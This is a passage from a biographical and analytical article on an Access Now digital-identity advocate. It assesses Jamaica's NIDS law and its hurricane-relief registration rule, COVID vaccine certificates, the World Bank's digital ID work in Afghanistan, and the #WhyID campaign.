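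In September she complained that "there is no moment where you have the power as a citizen to decide" what the government may hold. That is true of people who enrol, since they cannot choose which required details to give, but enrolment was to be voluntary, so citizens could refuse. How free they are to refuse depends on what they can still do without the card. The coalition had asked for a guarantee that basic goods and services would never require it.

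By late November 2021 both houses had passed the Act. Jamaicans for Justice acknowledged that the Act included several recommendations but listed six remaining problems, according to Our Today's *Parliament-approved NIDS Bill continues to be problematic, says JFJ* (2021).

### The August 2022 article

Arroyo's profile also lists Access Now's *The Jamaica NIDS digital identification program*, published on 3 August 2022, a few weeks before a planned pilot. It praises the final law, in which legislators had removed the tax number from the data that NIDS collects and provided alternatives for people physically unable to give fingerprints. The Data Protection Act had also taken effect at the start of that year, before the new system.

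Access Now objected that the system could still collect up to 16 types of information and that the Act had no rule on deleting data once the programme no longer needed them. The Act allowed "any other law" to prescribe the disclosure of identity information, and it left open whether the databases would be decentralised. Access Now also criticised the government for holding the consultation only in English, because most Jamaicans speak Patois.

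The article lists as an improvement that the law now makes clear that NIDS keeps people's information even after they cancel their registration. This is one of the article's two weakest points. The law is clearer, but the article later condemns this kind of indefinite storage.

The other weak point is Access Now's use of figures from the Caribbean Policy Research Institute. It quotes them as showing that 25% of adults have a valid driver's licence, 43% a valid electoral card and 56% a valid passport, and concludes that everyone else has no legal identification. The figures do not show how many people hold more than one of these documents, so the share with none could be anything from zero to 44%. The need for better identification was still real. Graham (2020), in *Who Am I?*, the institute's study of what it costs Jamaicans to have no national card, put the share of adults unable to access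 a bank account at 13%.

### NIDS in 2026

Jamaicans can now use the NIDS card at all ten members of the country's bankers' association, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist* (2026). For a simple account, the card and a tax number are enough. Banks and other authorised organisations are also starting to connect to a data exchange platform that lets them verify a customer's identity with the customer's consent. Banks still accept passports, driver's licences and voter cards, so customers don't need the NIDS card there.

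The government has, however, decided that people must register with NIDS to receive disaster relief after Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. Holness said this would combat fraud and prevent duplication. A pastor, Jeffrey Shuttleworth, has asked the Supreme Court to quash the requirement, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Relief Lawsuit* (2026) reported on 27 November. The case appears to be pending.

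National Integrity Action, an anti-corruption group that had signed the coalition's submission in 2021, also objects. Its director, Gavin Myers, argued in RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief* that demanding strict identification right after a disaster slows aid. That argument is weaker now, more than a year after the storm. His stronger argument is that a register of recipients would not correct the faults the Auditor General had found in how the disaster agency tracked its stock and bought supplies.

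A unique number would make it harder to claim relief twice, so the government has a serious reason for the rule. But a family that needs money for a new roof is hardly enrolling voluntarily. The coalition had warned of this, and the relief rule is the best evidence so far that its warning was right.

### Vaccine certificates

In the spring of 2021, governments were considering digital certificates that would record who had been vaccinated against COVID-19. Some proposals would have tied the certificates to a person's government identity, and others would have set up a separate system, according to the library record of *Protocol for exclusion*, Access Now's paper on the subject. Arroyo's profile lists the paper under 2 June 2021, but Access Now's page of posts on freedom of movement dates its press release to 23 April. Neither the release nor the library record lists any authors, so the paper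 cannot be credited to her.

Access Now's release on *Protocol for exclusion* quotes her warning of "a world where people are split between haves and havenots". Some countries had secured enough vaccine for everyone and others had none, so requiring a certificate for travel would shut out people who had never been able to get a dose. In countries such as Israel and Denmark, certificates could also decide who entered places at home. *Protocol for exclusion* also warned that certificates would require mass collection of health data and entrench centralised identity systems after the pandemic.

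Governments wanted certificates so that life could return to normal sooner, and keeping everyone at home until every country had vaccines would also have been harmful. The objection about unequal vaccine supply also applies to paper cards, since an unvaccinated traveller can't get either kind of certificate. It supports exemptions, such as accepting a negative test. The objections about health data and central databases are more specific to digital certificates, and a government could partly address them by issuing signed certificates that inspectors can check without consulting a database.

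### The World Bank and Afghanistan

Access Now published *We need to talk about digital ID* on 15 October 2021. The piece appears on Arroyo's profile but has no byline. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had just held their annual meeting without putting digital identity on the agenda, although the Bank was working on it in 41 countries.

The Bank argues for digital identity systems because people without identification have trouble getting public services or taking part in the economy. The United Nations' development goals include legal identity for all, and the Bank sees these systems as a way to reach that goal. In Afghanistan, it wanted women as well as men to have legal identification, and it reported some success with a biometric electronic card, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID a surprising, qualified success for women in Afghanistan*.

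Access Now replied that the same records could now endanger the women they were supposed to help, above all human rights defenders and journalists. Even if a government respects its citizens, a less respectful one may later take over its database. Access Now also cited cases from India, Uganda and Kenya in which identity programmes had kept people from public services. It asked the Bank to investigate whether a country needs such a system before supporting one, and to involve local civil society.

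The Afghan example is weaker than it looks. Access Now's *Digital identity* (2022), a later post that is not on Arroyo's profile, also said that the Bank promoted Afghanistan's biometric system. Access Now withdrew that statement after finding that recent funding had gone to enrolment for the paper identity document, the Tazkira, not the electronic version launched in 2018. The correction mostly concerns money, and the Bank may have encouraged the electronic card without paying for it. Some of the biometric equipment the Taliban captured had also belonged to the US military, so the Bank was not responsible for it.

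The general danger is the same whoever paid. CHRGJ (2022), a report from a human rights centre at New York University, accepts that the Bank and its partners mean well but links the model they promote to large-scale human rights violations. People still disagree about whether poor countries can get the benefits with less data. A woman who needs a document to collect a benefit may not need her fingerprints kept in a central file, though without one it is harder to catch people who register twice.

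### #WhyID and Arroyo's part in it

The #WhyID campaign also questions the need for digital identity programmes. It began with an open letter on 21 October 2019, in which more than 60 organisations, technologists and experts asked governments, the United Nations and development funders to evaluate how these programmes affect human rights and whether they are the best tool for vulnerable people. Scoop's *Human rights groups press for evaluation of digital ID* (2019) quotes Aggarwal for Access Now, not Arroyo.

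In September 2022 more than 70 organisations, researchers and activists wrote a second letter to the World Bank. Access Now's *#WhyID* summarises the letter's main demand, that the Bank stop supporting harmful models of digital identity. The signatories also wanted the Bank to pay for an independent review of its role. They could cite a partial success, because the Bank had recently delayed funds for a programme in Nigeria until data protection rules were in place.

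Access Now's *Marianne Díaz Hernández (Archived Bio)* lists Díaz Hernández, a Venezuelan lawyer, as #WhyID Campaigner. Arroyo's role in the campaign is less clear. Her post as digital identity lead dealt with the same subject, and the August 2022 article on Jamaica applies the campaign's question to that country in a section headed "First, ask: #WhyID?". There is no evidence that she founded or ran the campaign.

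### Memberships, speaking and later career

According to Access Now, Arroyo belonged to Women in Identity, which works for diversity in the identity industry, and to an interest group on trustworthy digital identity at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Her profile does not list the dates she joined or any office she held in either group.

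Few records of her public speaking are available. RightsCon has a speaker biography of her from her years as a policy associate, so she probably appeared at the conference between 2019 and 2021. The biography doesn't list a session, so the date and subject of any talk there are unconfirmed.

Access Now has archived her profile, so she seems to have left some time after the Jamaica article of August 2022, but the organisation has not published a date or reason. No dated source lists a current post for her.
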